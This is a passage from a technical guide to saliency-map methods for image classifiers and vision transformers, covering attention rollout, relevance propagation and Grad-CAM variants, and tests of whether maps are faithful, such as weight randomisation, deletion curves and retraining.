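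FastSHAP is less exposed to the problem because its loss doesn't use the labels. It trains on every class equally, and each value has to help predict how the surrogate's score changes when regions disappear. P-TAME uses the classifier's own predictions instead of labels, and its maps for ResNet-50 changed sharply when Ntrougkas and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones. But a trained P-TAME explainer receives only the image, so its map for a given class stays the same when the classifier changes, unless someone retrains the explainer. A developer who updates the classifier therefore gets no warning that the maps are out of date. With the invented figures, every update would take another 20 hours, and the explainer would have to process another 6,000 images to make up that time.

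Unfamiliar images pose a similar risk. The proof behind FastSHAP covers only images like those in training, and assumes enough data and perfect training. FastSHAP still beat most of the other methods when trained on a quarter of the Imagenette training pictures, but that experiment didn't test it on new kinds of pictures. A forgery detector may be given images from a generator that didn't exist when its explainer was trained. RISE would at least run the detector on the new image, while the explainer would rely on what it learned from older ones.

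A developer can check for both problems by computing FastSHAP's training loss on a sample of new images. This means hiding random sets of regions, running the current classifier, and comparing its scores with those the map predicts. Even exact Shapley values usually leave some error, but if the error is much larger than it was on the original test images, the explainer probably needs retraining.

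## Computing maps for vision transformers

Researchers developed most gradient methods on convolutional networks, where each cell in the final feature map responds mainly to the area of the image around its position. A vision transformer can move information between any two parts of the image from the first layer on, so a saliency method also has to trace the information at each position back to the parts of the image it came from.

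ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and turns each of the 196 patches into a token, a list of 768 numbers. It adds a summary token, which belongs to no patch. The tokens pass through 12 layers, and then a linear layer computes the class scores from the summary token alone. Some other transformers, such as Swin, compute the scores from the average of the patch tokens instead.

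Each layer mixes the tokens by attention. A layer of ViT-Base has 12 attention heads, and in each head every token i gives every token j a weight A_ij. The weights come from

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d),

where Q and K hold two sets of d numbers per token (queries and keys) that the head computes from the tokens. The weights that one token gives out add up to 1. The head's output for token i is

O_i = Σ_j A_ij × V_j,

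where V_j, the value vector, is the content that token j passes on. The layer adds the combined output of its heads to the token's existing numbers. This addition is a bypass connection, because the old content continues unchanged alongside the new. A small network then processes each token separately, with a bypass of its own.

### Why attention is not importance

Suppose the summary token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.8 and patch 2 a weight of 0.2. A map of the weights shows patch 1 four times as bright as patch 2. But if the value vector from patch 1 has no effect on the "dog" score, and the one from patch 2 would raise it by 5 at a weight of 1, then patch 1 contributes 0.8 × 0 = 0 to the score and patch 2 contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1.

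Attention weights also don't measure how much a head matters. They add up to 1 even if the head's output is tiny compared with what the residual connection carries. For a given image, they are also the same whether the map is meant to explain the "dog" score or the "cat" score, because the network computes them before any class score.

A further problem is that each layer mixes information between tokens, so by the last layer the token that started as patch 1 may consist largely of content from patch 2. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect in a six-layer text transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the summary token's attention was 0.69 in the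 first layer, close to zero in the middle layers and 0.29 in the last.

### Last-layer attention and rollout

The simplest map is the summary token's attention weights in the last layer, averaged over the heads and arranged in a 14 by 14 grid. It is the same for every class and needs only the forward pass that classifies the image.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, tries to trace the content back to the original patches. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix I to represent the bypass, and multiplies the layers together:

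Â = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × I, and rollout = Â_L × … × Â_2 × Â_1.

The map is the summary token's row of the product. The example below has two patches and two layers, with rounded weights. Each triple lists a token's weights on the summary token, patch 1 and patch 2.

| Receiving token | Attention A | With bypass, Â |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, summary | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Layer 1, patch 1 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
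| Layer 1, patch 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Layer 2, summary | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |

The last row gives the shares in which to combine the three rows above it:

0.5 × (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) + 0.4 × (0, 0.5, 0.5) + 0.1 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.25, 0.325, 0.425).

Last-layer attention gives patch 1 a weight of 0.8 and patch 2 a weight of 0.2. Rollout gives patch 2 the larger weight, 0.425 compared with 0.325 for patch 1, because half the content of the patch 1 token came from patch 2 before the last layer.

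That order depends on the equal mix. If the bypass carried 90% of the content and attention 10%, the same calculation would give (0.81, 0.117, 0.073), and patch 1 would rank first again. The real proportions vary from token to token, and rollout doesn't measure them. Some papers, including *GMAR* (2025), write A + I without the halves, which for plain rollout only multiplies the map by a constant.

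Rollout is also class-agnostic and needs no extra pass. In Abnar and Zuidema's verb task, its correlation with the effect of replacing words was 0.71, compared with 0.29 for last-layer attention. On a text sentiment classifier, its correlation with input gradients was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* defends rollout on the grounds that it reflects how a transformer routes information more closely than gradient methods do. That is a fair reason to use rollout for studying routing, but it still leaves out the value vectors and has the limits of any class-agnostic map. Being class-agnostic matters less when each picture has one subject, which is the reason Kibria and Lafond (2026) give in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* for using rollout on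 photographs of single birds. They also computed a class-specific map.

### Weighting attention by its gradient

Gradient-weighted rollout replaces each layer's matrix with

Ā = I + average over heads of max(0, ∇A ⊙ A),

where ∇A holds the gradient of the target score with respect to each attention weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. It then multiplies the layers together as before. The map is class-specific and takes one backward pass.

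The gradient accounts for the value vectors, which the raw attention weight leaves out. The head's output O_i is a sum of value vectors V_j weighted by A_ij, so the gradient of the target score with respect to A_ij is the rate at which the score changes as more of V_j is added to O_i. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the gradients are 0 and 5, so the products of weight and gradient are 0 and 1, and patch 2 gets all the credit from that head. As in Grad-CAM, setting negative values to zero hides evidence against the class.

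This is a simplified form of an earlier method from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020). The original uses ∇A ⊙ R, where R is the relevance of each attention weight. It computes R with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, so it needs a relevance pass as well as the backward pass for the gradients.

When the two branches at a bypass connection nearly cancel, ordinary relevance propagation gives them very large shares, such as 100 and −99. Chefer and colleagues rescale the branches by their absolute size, which changes these shares to about 0.503 and 0.497. The total is still 1, but the second branch now counts in favour of the class instead of against it.

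They tested the maps on ViT-Base by masking pixels in ImageNet pictures, highest-ranked first, and averaging the accuracy, so lower is better. Their method scored 17.0%, rollout 20.1%, last-layer attention 24.0% and an older form of relevance propagation 41.9%. With the lowest-ranked pixels masked first, where higher is better, their method only narrowly beat rollout, 54.2% to 53.1%. Explaining the correct class instead of the predicted one improved their method's score on the first test to 16.0%. It barely changed the score of the older relevance method, whose maps for two objects in one picture looked nearly the same.

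### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, carry relevance all the way to the pixels, without multiplying attention matrices together. Their method needs one backward pass with modified rules and is class-specific. The main rules are these:

- **Weights times values.** Each product A_ij × V_j passes half its relevance to the weight and half to the value. A product with a relevance of 4 gives 2 to each.
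- **Softmax.** If the inputs are x_i, the outputs s_i and the outputs' relevances R_i, input i receives x_i × (R_i − s_i × Σ_j R_j). For example, inputs of 1 and 0 give outputs of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first output has a relevance of 1, the first input receives 0.27 and the second receives nothing. The remaining 0.73 goes to a constant term and never reaches the image.
- **Normalisation.** Transformers repeatedly rescale each token to a standard spread. The rule treats the divisor as a fixed number, so relevance passes through unchanged.
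- **Linear layers.** In vision transformers, a setting called γ gives positive weights extra influence when a layer divides relevance, which reduces noise.

An alternative, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values, so it misses a patch that matters only because it directs attention to another patch. AttnLRP can credit such a patch, but its softmax rule loses relevance. In a test by Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (*HiLRP*, 2026), AttnLRP's treatment of attention retained 0.29 of the total relevance and CP-LRP's retained 0.82.

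On ViT-Base, Achtibat and colleagues masked pictures in both orders and measured the area between the two curves, where higher is better. AttnLRP scored 6.19, KernelSHAP 4.71, gradient-weighted rollout 2.60 and plain rollout 1.31. Most of AttnLRP's advantage came from using γ in the linear layers. CP-LRP scored 2.53 without γ and 6.06 with it, so AttnLRP's new attention rules added only 0.13. They acknowledge that γ must be tuned carefully.

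### Grad-CAM on patch tokens

Grad-CAM needs a grid of activations, and the patch tokens in ViT-Base can supply one with 14 by 14 cells and 768 channels. A developer can use the patch tokens that enter the last layer. The tokens that leave it give a blank map, because the class scores depend only on the summary token at that point and so the gradient for every patch is zero. Swin averages its final patch tokens, so Grad-CAM works there much as it does on ResNet-50. The map is class-specific, and computing it takes a partial backward pass.

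The grid shows each token's position, but the token's content may have come from other patches. In the rollout example, half of the patch 1 token's content came from patch 2 after a single layer, but Grad-CAM would attribute all of it to patch 1.

The name Grad-CAM also refers to different computations in different programs. Chefer and colleagues applied it to the summary token's attention in the last layer, and it scored 34.1% in their first masking test, worse than the unweighted attention. That result is little evidence of how well a version that uses the patch tokens would do.

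| Method | Class-specific | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | No | None |
| Attention rollout | No | None |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | Yes | 1 backward |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | Yes | 1 backward, 1 relevance |
| AttnLRP | Yes | 1 modified backward |
| Grad-CAM on patch tokens | Yes | 1 partial backward |

### Two comparisons from 2026

In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) compared eleven methods, including their own, GradSkip, on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. GradSkip weights each head by its gradients and by how concentrated its attention is, and it estimates the share of the bypass instead of fixing it at one half. Some of the results for ViT-Base are below, with removed pixels replaced by the average colour. The first score is the insertion result minus the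 deletion result, and higher is better.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing game | Billion operations per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 86.8% | 69 |
| MUTEX (masks built from attention) | 0.43 | 86.1% | 1,003 |
| Finer-CAM (a Grad-CAM variant) | 0.37 | 80.5% | 85 |
| RISE | 0.30 | 75.3% | 140,927 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.29 | 76.8% | 378 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 48.4% | 67 |

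GradSkip's lead depends on its settings. Without the threshold that discards weak heads, its score falls to 0.37, level with Finer-CAM's. Buratti and colleagues examined the settings on images from ImageNet's validation set, which also supplied the test images, so the lead may be somewhat smaller on new data.

AttnLRP does far worse here than in its developers' test. A different γ might explain part of the gap, although Buratti and colleagues report tuning every method. Nishankar and colleagues also ran AttnLRP on a ViT-Base network, and the maps' brightest point fell on the object in 78 of 100 pictures. Chance is unlikely to produce a 30-point difference in 100 pictures. The networks, the pictures or the programs must have differed in some way that matters. A reader can't tell from "AttnLRP" in a caption which version made the map.

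The study by Nishankar and colleagues covers 15 methods and ten networks, including transformers that restrict attention to small windows or merge patches between layers. Rollout isn't defined for these transformers because they have no sequence of attention matrices over one fixed set of patches. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the object in every picture when the network was Swin, but in only 55% of pictures when it was EfficientViT-B2, which uses a different form of attention.

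AttnLRP has no rules for merging patches. When Nishankar and colleagues applied it to Swin, the map's values added up to 3.08 times the class score, and on another network, PVT, they added up to zero. The brightest point still fell on the object in 98% of pictures with Swin and 80% with PVT, so a localisation test would not have revealed the fault. Comparing the map's total with the class score would have revealed it, and takes one line of code. HiLRP, their own extension of relevance propagation, doesn't fully pass this check either, since its pixel totals on five such networks ranged from 0.13 to 0.77 of the score.

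### When the code hides the weights

Many programs compute attention with a fused routine such as FlashAttention, which works through the matrix A in blocks and returns only the output O. It saves a lot of memory by never storing the full matrix. ViT-Base has 144 heads, each with 197 by 197 attention weights, and together these weights take about 22 megabytes at four bytes each. For an image 1,024 pixels wide, they would take 9.7 gigabytes.

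Rollout multiplies attention weights, so it can't work if the attention routine doesn't return them. Some programs collect the weights from an intermediate step that the fused routine skips, and end up with an empty list. Gradient-weighted methods also need the gradient of A, which software usually discards even when it keeps A. The remedy is to switch to the plain attention code while making maps, then check that the class scores match those of the original program. CP-LRP can keep the fused routine, because treating the queries and keys as constants has the same effect as treating the weights as constants.

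Relevance methods can fail without any error message. Nishankar and colleagues found that timm, a widely used library of image models, has its own versions of some normalisation layers that can bypass a modified rule. Doubling a token's numbers doesn't change the normalised result, so without the rule the token's relevance adds up to zero. Their program stops if any normalisation layer runs unmodified.

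### Models that join vision and language

A vision-language model turns an image into tokens and writes text about it one word at a time, so the target score is that of a word or a whole answer. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several maps on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 1,000 captioned photographs. They rescaled the model's log-likelihood for its own output so that the full image scores 100 and a blank one scores 0. Removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the score to 73.5 for raw attention, 58.5 for rollout, 52.9 for AttnLRP and 50.3 for their own map. Their map multiplies each attention weight by the value vector's effect on the word's score and sums the results over all heads and layers. It needs no extra pass, but it ignores content that reaches the word through other tokens.

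Rollout has an added problem in these models because each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias rollout towards the start of the input, but *AtMan* (2023) found large artefacts at the last two image patches. On photographs with marked objects, the paper's adapted version of rollout reached an average precision of 43.6. AtMan's own method, which suppresses tokens inside the network and measures the effect on the output, reached 65.5.

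## Testing whether a map is faithful to the classifier

Conflicting results like those for AttnLRP are hard to interpret without knowing how the tests work and how they go wrong. A user with limited time should start with a test that can rule out a method, then measure how faithful the remaining methods' maps are.

### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a classifier should change if the classifier loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test maps. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with random numbers, working back from the output one block at a time. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. In a second version they randomised one layer and left the others alone.

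Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed at any stage of the randomisation. Even when every weight was random and the network could no longer recognise a bird, the maps still showed one. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, so Adebayo and colleagues count those two methods as passing.

With integrated gradients, and with the gradient multiplied by the input, the bird remained visible after several blocks were randomized, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 10 and 10, and gradients of 1, −2, 2 and −1. The map is 0, 0, 20 and −10. If randomization changes the gradients to −2, 1, −1 and 2, the map becomes 0, 0, −10 and 20. The signs have swapped, but a heatmap of absolute values is still dark in the first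 two places and bright in the last two. Anyone who runs this test on integrated gradients should therefore compare the signed values as well as the picture.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that draws the outlines in an image without any classifier, and some looked strikingly similar. The researchers attribute this to the structure of convolutional networks. In a network with a single 3 by 3 filter followed by ReLU, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even a random filter produces outlines.

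A related test randomises the labels. The developer shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised them, which Adebayo and colleagues defined as more than 95% accuracy on the training set. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps resemble those of the properly trained network, the method isn't showing what connects the images to their labels. The test requires a full training run, but it can be worthwhile for a medical classifier. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* applied it to networks that detect glaucoma in retinal photographs. The median correlation between the two networks' maps reached 0.75 for guided backpropagation, and the study dropped that method and one other.

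### Objections to the randomisation test

The result depends on how the user compares the maps. When measured by SSIM, which compares local patterns in two images, Adebayo and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps stayed about as close to the originals as their guided backpropagation maps did. Hedström (2024) points out that such measures also favour noisy methods. Two noisy maps have a low correlation whatever the network has learned, so the plain gradient may pass partly because it is noisy. Randomising from the output backwards causes another problem. The early layers keep their trained weights and still pass useful information forward, so even a faithful method can be expected to produce somewhat similar maps. Comparing the original network with a completely randomised one avoids this.

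The choice of images also affects the result of a test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contain two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network needed for its task, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. In a photograph with one object, trained and random networks may both produce a map of that object because there is little else to mark. The two-object result shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, at least in an easy case, but it doesn't show that the maps are faithful when those for two classes of one network are nearly the same.

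A correlation after randomisation also needs reference values to compare it with. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* uses a ceiling and a floor. The study trained 25 versions of the final layer, and the ceiling is the agreement between maps from two halves of that set. The floor is the agreement with the map of a different image of the same class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ceiling is 0.9 and the floor is 0.4. A correlation of 0.85 after randomisation would then mean that the map barely depends on the weights, while 0.45 would be close to what two unrelated images produce. Without the floor, a user might take 0.45 for a partial failure.

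Passing is a low standard in any case. A map that marked exactly the wrong regions would also change when the weights did.

### Deletion and insertion curves

In the version of the removal test that Petsiuk and colleagues popularised, the user removes pixels in steps, for example a fifth of the image at a time, starting with the brightest in the map. The user then plots the score after each step against the share of the image removed. The result is the area under this deletion curve, and a smaller area is better.

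| Share of image removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, map's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score, random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

To find the area, the user averages each pair of neighbouring scores, adds up the averages and multiplies by the width of a step. This gives 0.2 × (0.65 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.26 for the map and 0.2 × (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.56 for the random order, so the map beats random order by 0.30.

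The map's area of 0.26 means little without random order's 0.56 for comparison. If the classifier had been less sure of the image, and every score in the random row were a third as high, random order would have an area of 0.19 and look better than the map. Areas are comparable only for the same images, classifier and replacement. A single random order can also have a low area by chance, so averaging several is better.

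The insertion test instead starts from a blank image and restores the regions the map marks brightest first, and a higher area is better. If both tests use the same replacement, restoring the top fifth produces the same picture as deleting the bottom four fifths, so insertion is a deletion test that starts with the lowest-ranked regions. The two tests can disagree when evidence is redundant. If either of two regions is enough for the class, a map that marks only one of them does well on insertion, because the score recovers when that region returns, but badly on deletion, because the other region keeps the score up.

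A faithful map must at least beat a random order. *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification* tested methods on vision transformers that classified images of lymph nodes, and found that every method beat random maps (p < 10⁻³⁵). A p-value that small rules out chance, but it doesn't show that any of the maps was good, because it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap.

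### Retraining after removal

Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, the test that Hooker, Erhan and colleagues devised, tries to separate the effect of lost evidence from the effect of strange-looking images:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels of each image, for example the top 50%, with a fixed colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
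4. Repeat with other percentages, and with random rankings.

The new network has trained on images with holes, so such images are no longer unfamiliar inputs. If its accuracy is low, the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image doesn't supply. In keep-and-retrain, the developer instead keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, and a good map should leave accuracy high. FastCAM's ImageNet scores subtract the accuracy with those pixels removed from the accuracy with only those pixels kept. Hooker and colleagues found that several methods did about as well as a random ranking.

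Retraining is slow. Testing four methods and a random ranking at five percentages, with three training runs each, requires 75 new networks. A more serious problem is that none of these networks is the classifier the user wants to explain. If a pneumonia detector relies on the metal token in an X-ray, a faithful map marks the token. But when the token is removed, the new network can learn to use the lungs instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the map appears unfaithful. ROAR measures which parts of the images contain useful information, and these may not be the parts a particular classifier used. For example, *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics* kept a small share of the features that a neural network's maps ranked highest in brain scans, set the rest to zero and trained a support vector machine, a much simpler kind of classifier. The support vector machine performed much better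 with these features than with random ones, so they were informative, but it may have used them quite differently from the neural network.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map follows the outline of a bird exactly, blanking the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. The new network can learn to recognise birds by that hole, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a worse ROAR score for being precise. In keep-and-retrain, the outline of the remaining pixels also reveals the class, but this improves the map's score. A score that subtracts one accuracy from the other, as FastCAM's does, may cancel part of this error.

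ROAD, short for remove and debias, makes removed pixels harder to detect and needs no retraining. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, including neighbours that are themselves missing, and adds a little noise. In a row of four pixels that reads 10, missing, missing, 40, each missing value must be the average of the two beside it, which gives 20 and 30. Without the noise, the filled areas would be unnaturally smooth and a network could still detect their shape. ROAD works best for small gaps. It fills a large gap with a blurred patch that may still look strange, and a detector trained to find retouched areas may respond to the filling itself.

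### Seven methods on breast MRI scans

Poolpol and colleagues' study shows most clearly how much the replacement for removed patches matters. They used 1,022 scans, each of one breast and labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer that analyses each slice of a scan and then combines the slices. They used 792 scans for training and 114 for validation, and computed maps for the remaining 116. They then removed patches in steps of 5% and averaged the deletion areas over the three classes.

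Five of the seven methods are class-specific, including Grad-SAM, which weights attention by the gradient for the chosen class, and GMAR, which uses gradients to weight the attention heads. The fixed black and white values were ten standard deviations below and above the average brightness, outside the range of the test scans. "Minimum" is the darkest value in the scan itself. Attention masking removes the patch from the transformer's computation.

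| Order of removal | Black | White | Minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM's score barely changes across the four replacements, but the score for random order varies. Grad-CAM leads random order by 0.008 under black masking, where their 95% intervals overlap, and by 0.176 under attention masking, where the intervals are far apart. A study that left out random order would have made the four replacements appear to agree.

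The first few black patches probably already make the scan unreadable to the classifier. If a three-class network gives every ruined image the same probabilities, they average one third across the classes, and all the scores in the black column are close to one third. Poolpol and colleagues called attention masking the most principled way to remove a patch and used it for the rest of the study. The wider gap between methods is what one would expect if black patches were hiding real differences, though a wider gap alone doesn't prove that a test is better. Convolutional networks can't mask patches in exactly this way because their filters need a value at every position.

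Even with attention masking, the study doesn't settle which of the top two methods is better. Grad-CAM has the higher insertion score, 0.637 against 0.621 for gradient-weighted rollout. Rollout has the better (lower) deletion score over the first 30% of patches removed, the part of a map most readers look at, with 0.110 against 0.117. The intervals overlap in both comparisons. HiResCAM does clearly worse than Grad-CAM on deletion, but its faithfulness guarantee doesn't apply here because this network has several layers after the grid.

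### Comparing class-specific and class-agnostic maps

The other two methods in the study, last-layer attention and attention rollout, are class-agnostic. A deletion test follows the score of one class, so a class-specific map has an advantage. To remove that advantage, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging each method's maps over the three classes, using the absolute size of the gradients. The deletion areas below all come from attention masking, where random order scored 0.512.

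| Method | Class-specific | Class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |

GMAR's class-specific score is 0.445 here and 0.412 in the previous table. The paper gives both figures without explaining the difference.

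Without class information, the best gradient method is only 0.004 ahead of last-layer attention, which takes no extra passes. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the class-specific methods' advantage comes from knowing the class, rather than from a better way of tracing the evidence. That knowledge helps someone who has to explain the label "malignant", but it means that a table ranking rollout below Grad-CAM may be comparing a method that ignores the class with one that uses it. The three methods that hardly changed apparently gained little from the class information they had. The averaged version of Grad-CAM was made for this comparison, so its poor score is not a reason to avoid Grad-CAM, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that their way of averaging is the best.

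The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. The paper rightly argues that an explanation should be faithful to a weak classifier as well as to a strong one, but the methods could rank differently on a better network or another task.

### Localisation scores and control maps

Intersection over union (IoU) is another common localisation score besides the pointing game, which checks only the brightest point. To compute it, we threshold the map to get a region, then divide the area the region shares with the object by the area the two cover together. If the region has 200 pixels, the object has 300 and they share 100, the IoU is 100/400, or 0.25.

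*Saliency-Bench*, a collection of eight test datasets, treats both scores as measures of alignment with people's annotations and uses an insertion curve to measure faithfulness. The separation is useful because the two kinds of score can rank methods differently. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, Grad-CAM++ ranked first on overlap with the marked tumour and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, ranked third. On deletion and insertion, SHAP ranked first and Grad-CAM++ second. The comparison isn't exact because the overlap ranking is for one network and the deletion and insertion ranking is an average of three. The overlap ranking was the same at three thresholds, and the study concludes that the differences reflect the quality of the maps. This consistency shows that the threshold didn't decide the ranking, but not that the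 network used the tissue inside the outlines.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) score localisation on mosaics made of several images of known classes. The heat in a map for "cat" should fall on the tile with the cat. With four tiles of equal size, a map that ignored the class would have about a quarter of its heat there on average. The test therefore catches class-agnostic maps that would pass on a photograph with one subject. However, it assumes that the classifier's evidence for "cat" is in the cat's tile, and a mosaic is an unusual image for most classifiers.

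Every score in this section needs a control map, and random order is only one of the possibilities.

| Control map | What a map rules out by beating it |
|---|---|
| Random patches | Any order would do as well |
| A blob in the centre | The subject is simply in the middle |
| The output of an edge detector | Outlines alone would do |
| The map of another image of the same class | The class always appears in the same place |
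| The map for a different class | The map suits every class equally |
| The map from a randomised network | The design of the network explains the map |

A blob at the centre of the image is often the hardest baseline to beat on ordinary photographs, and in Jalwana and colleagues' pointing game the plain gradient barely beat it. A random point has a 40% chance of hitting an object that fills 40% of the picture, so pointing scores are more informative when the objects are small.

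Random patches should be about as large as the bright areas in the map, because scattered pixels and solid patches damage an image in different ways. A simple way to match the size is to use a flipped or shifted copy of the map as the control.

### Stability

A small change to an image can alter its map considerably while the prediction stays the same. Someone may even be able to produce a map of their choice with an invisible change. To check for accidental instability, a user can add faint noise to the image or recompress it slightly differently, confirm that the target score has hardly changed, and compare the two maps.

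Stability alone doesn't show that a map is faithful, since a map that always shows a blob in the centre is perfectly stable. An unstable map can still be faithful, because the classifier may have switched to different evidence for the same answer.

OwnYourAI's *A Comparative Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Image Data*, a vendor's summary of a research comparison, reports stability and deletion tests of six methods on three networks and three image sets. The stability test measures how much a map changes relative to the change in the image. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad did best on both tests, LIME did poorly on both, and Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were fast but less faithful. The best average deletion area was 0.17, but the summary gives no score for random order, so we can't tell how much better than chance the best maps were. Two of the image sets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, consist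 of pictures 32 pixels wide. If the networks processed them at that size, ResNet-50's last grid had a single cell, so Grad-CAM could not show any detail.

"Stability" can also mean that a map stays much the same when the classifier is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, and two equally accurate models rely on them in opposite orders. A complete ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are often correlated, so a developer who retrains a classifier should expect some differences between the old maps and the new ones, even if both sets are faithful.

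### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods cannot reliably show how the score would respond if one feature changed a little. Users often want a map to show this, for example to learn whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark on an X-ray. The theorems cover integrated gradients, SHAP and every other method that is linear and shares their completeness property. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone.

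Suppose a classifier f has a single input, equal to 1, and the baseline is 0. Completeness then fixes that input's attribution at f(1) − f(0), however f behaves between 0 and 1.

| Classifier | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | Value of the input | Effect of raising the input slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a straight line | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Score rises |
| B, up and then down | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Score falls |

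A user who sees only the value 1 cannot tell which classifier produced it. Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that, for any behaviour near the input and any value, some model has that behaviour and receives that value. So a value of zero doesn't show that the score ignores a feature, and a positive value doesn't show that increasing the feature raises the score.

They state the consequence as a limit on tests. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the map which of two behaviours a model has. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity its lowest chance over all models with the second. Then

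specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on these methods has a better guarantee than a coin.

The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a continuous range of values around its present one, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small range being asked about, as a black baseline usually does. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with a function made of two linear pieces everywhere else. ReLU networks of modest size can do this if the behaviour is itself piecewise linear. Linear models can't, and most methods explain them correctly.

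For a small enough change, the plain gradient answers the question. It is 1 for classifier A and −2 for classifier B. But the gradient can be misleading about larger changes, as it is when a score has saturated.

The theorems concern the worst case over a family of models, and training might produce only models for which the maps are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on real data, with ten retrained networks and 20 test examples per dataset. On tabular data, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing, while simple local methods such as the gradient could do better. On images, every method they tried was close to guessing, including the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. They treated single pixels as features and mostly reported changes of up to 10% of a pixel's range. Such changes hardly affect most classifiers, so the image result may not carry over to whole regions,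 although the theorems extend to groups of features.

The theorems don't cover methods that aren't complete and linear, such as RISE and SMOE Scale, but that is no evidence that these methods answer the question any better. The theorems also don't apply to replacing a feature with its baseline, because they concern nearby changes and this one is large. For classifiers A and B, the value 1 is exactly how much the score falls when 0 replaces the input. When many features interact, the match is no longer exact, because the method has to divide their joint effects among them.

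Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding on the question, then testing it directly by running the model many times on suitably changed inputs. To learn whether a detector depends on a watermark, a user can alter only the watermark on an X-ray in several ways and record the scores. This takes a few dozen forward passes and tests one region that the user has already chosen, so a saliency map is still useful for finding regions to test.

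## Choosing a method for a given time budget

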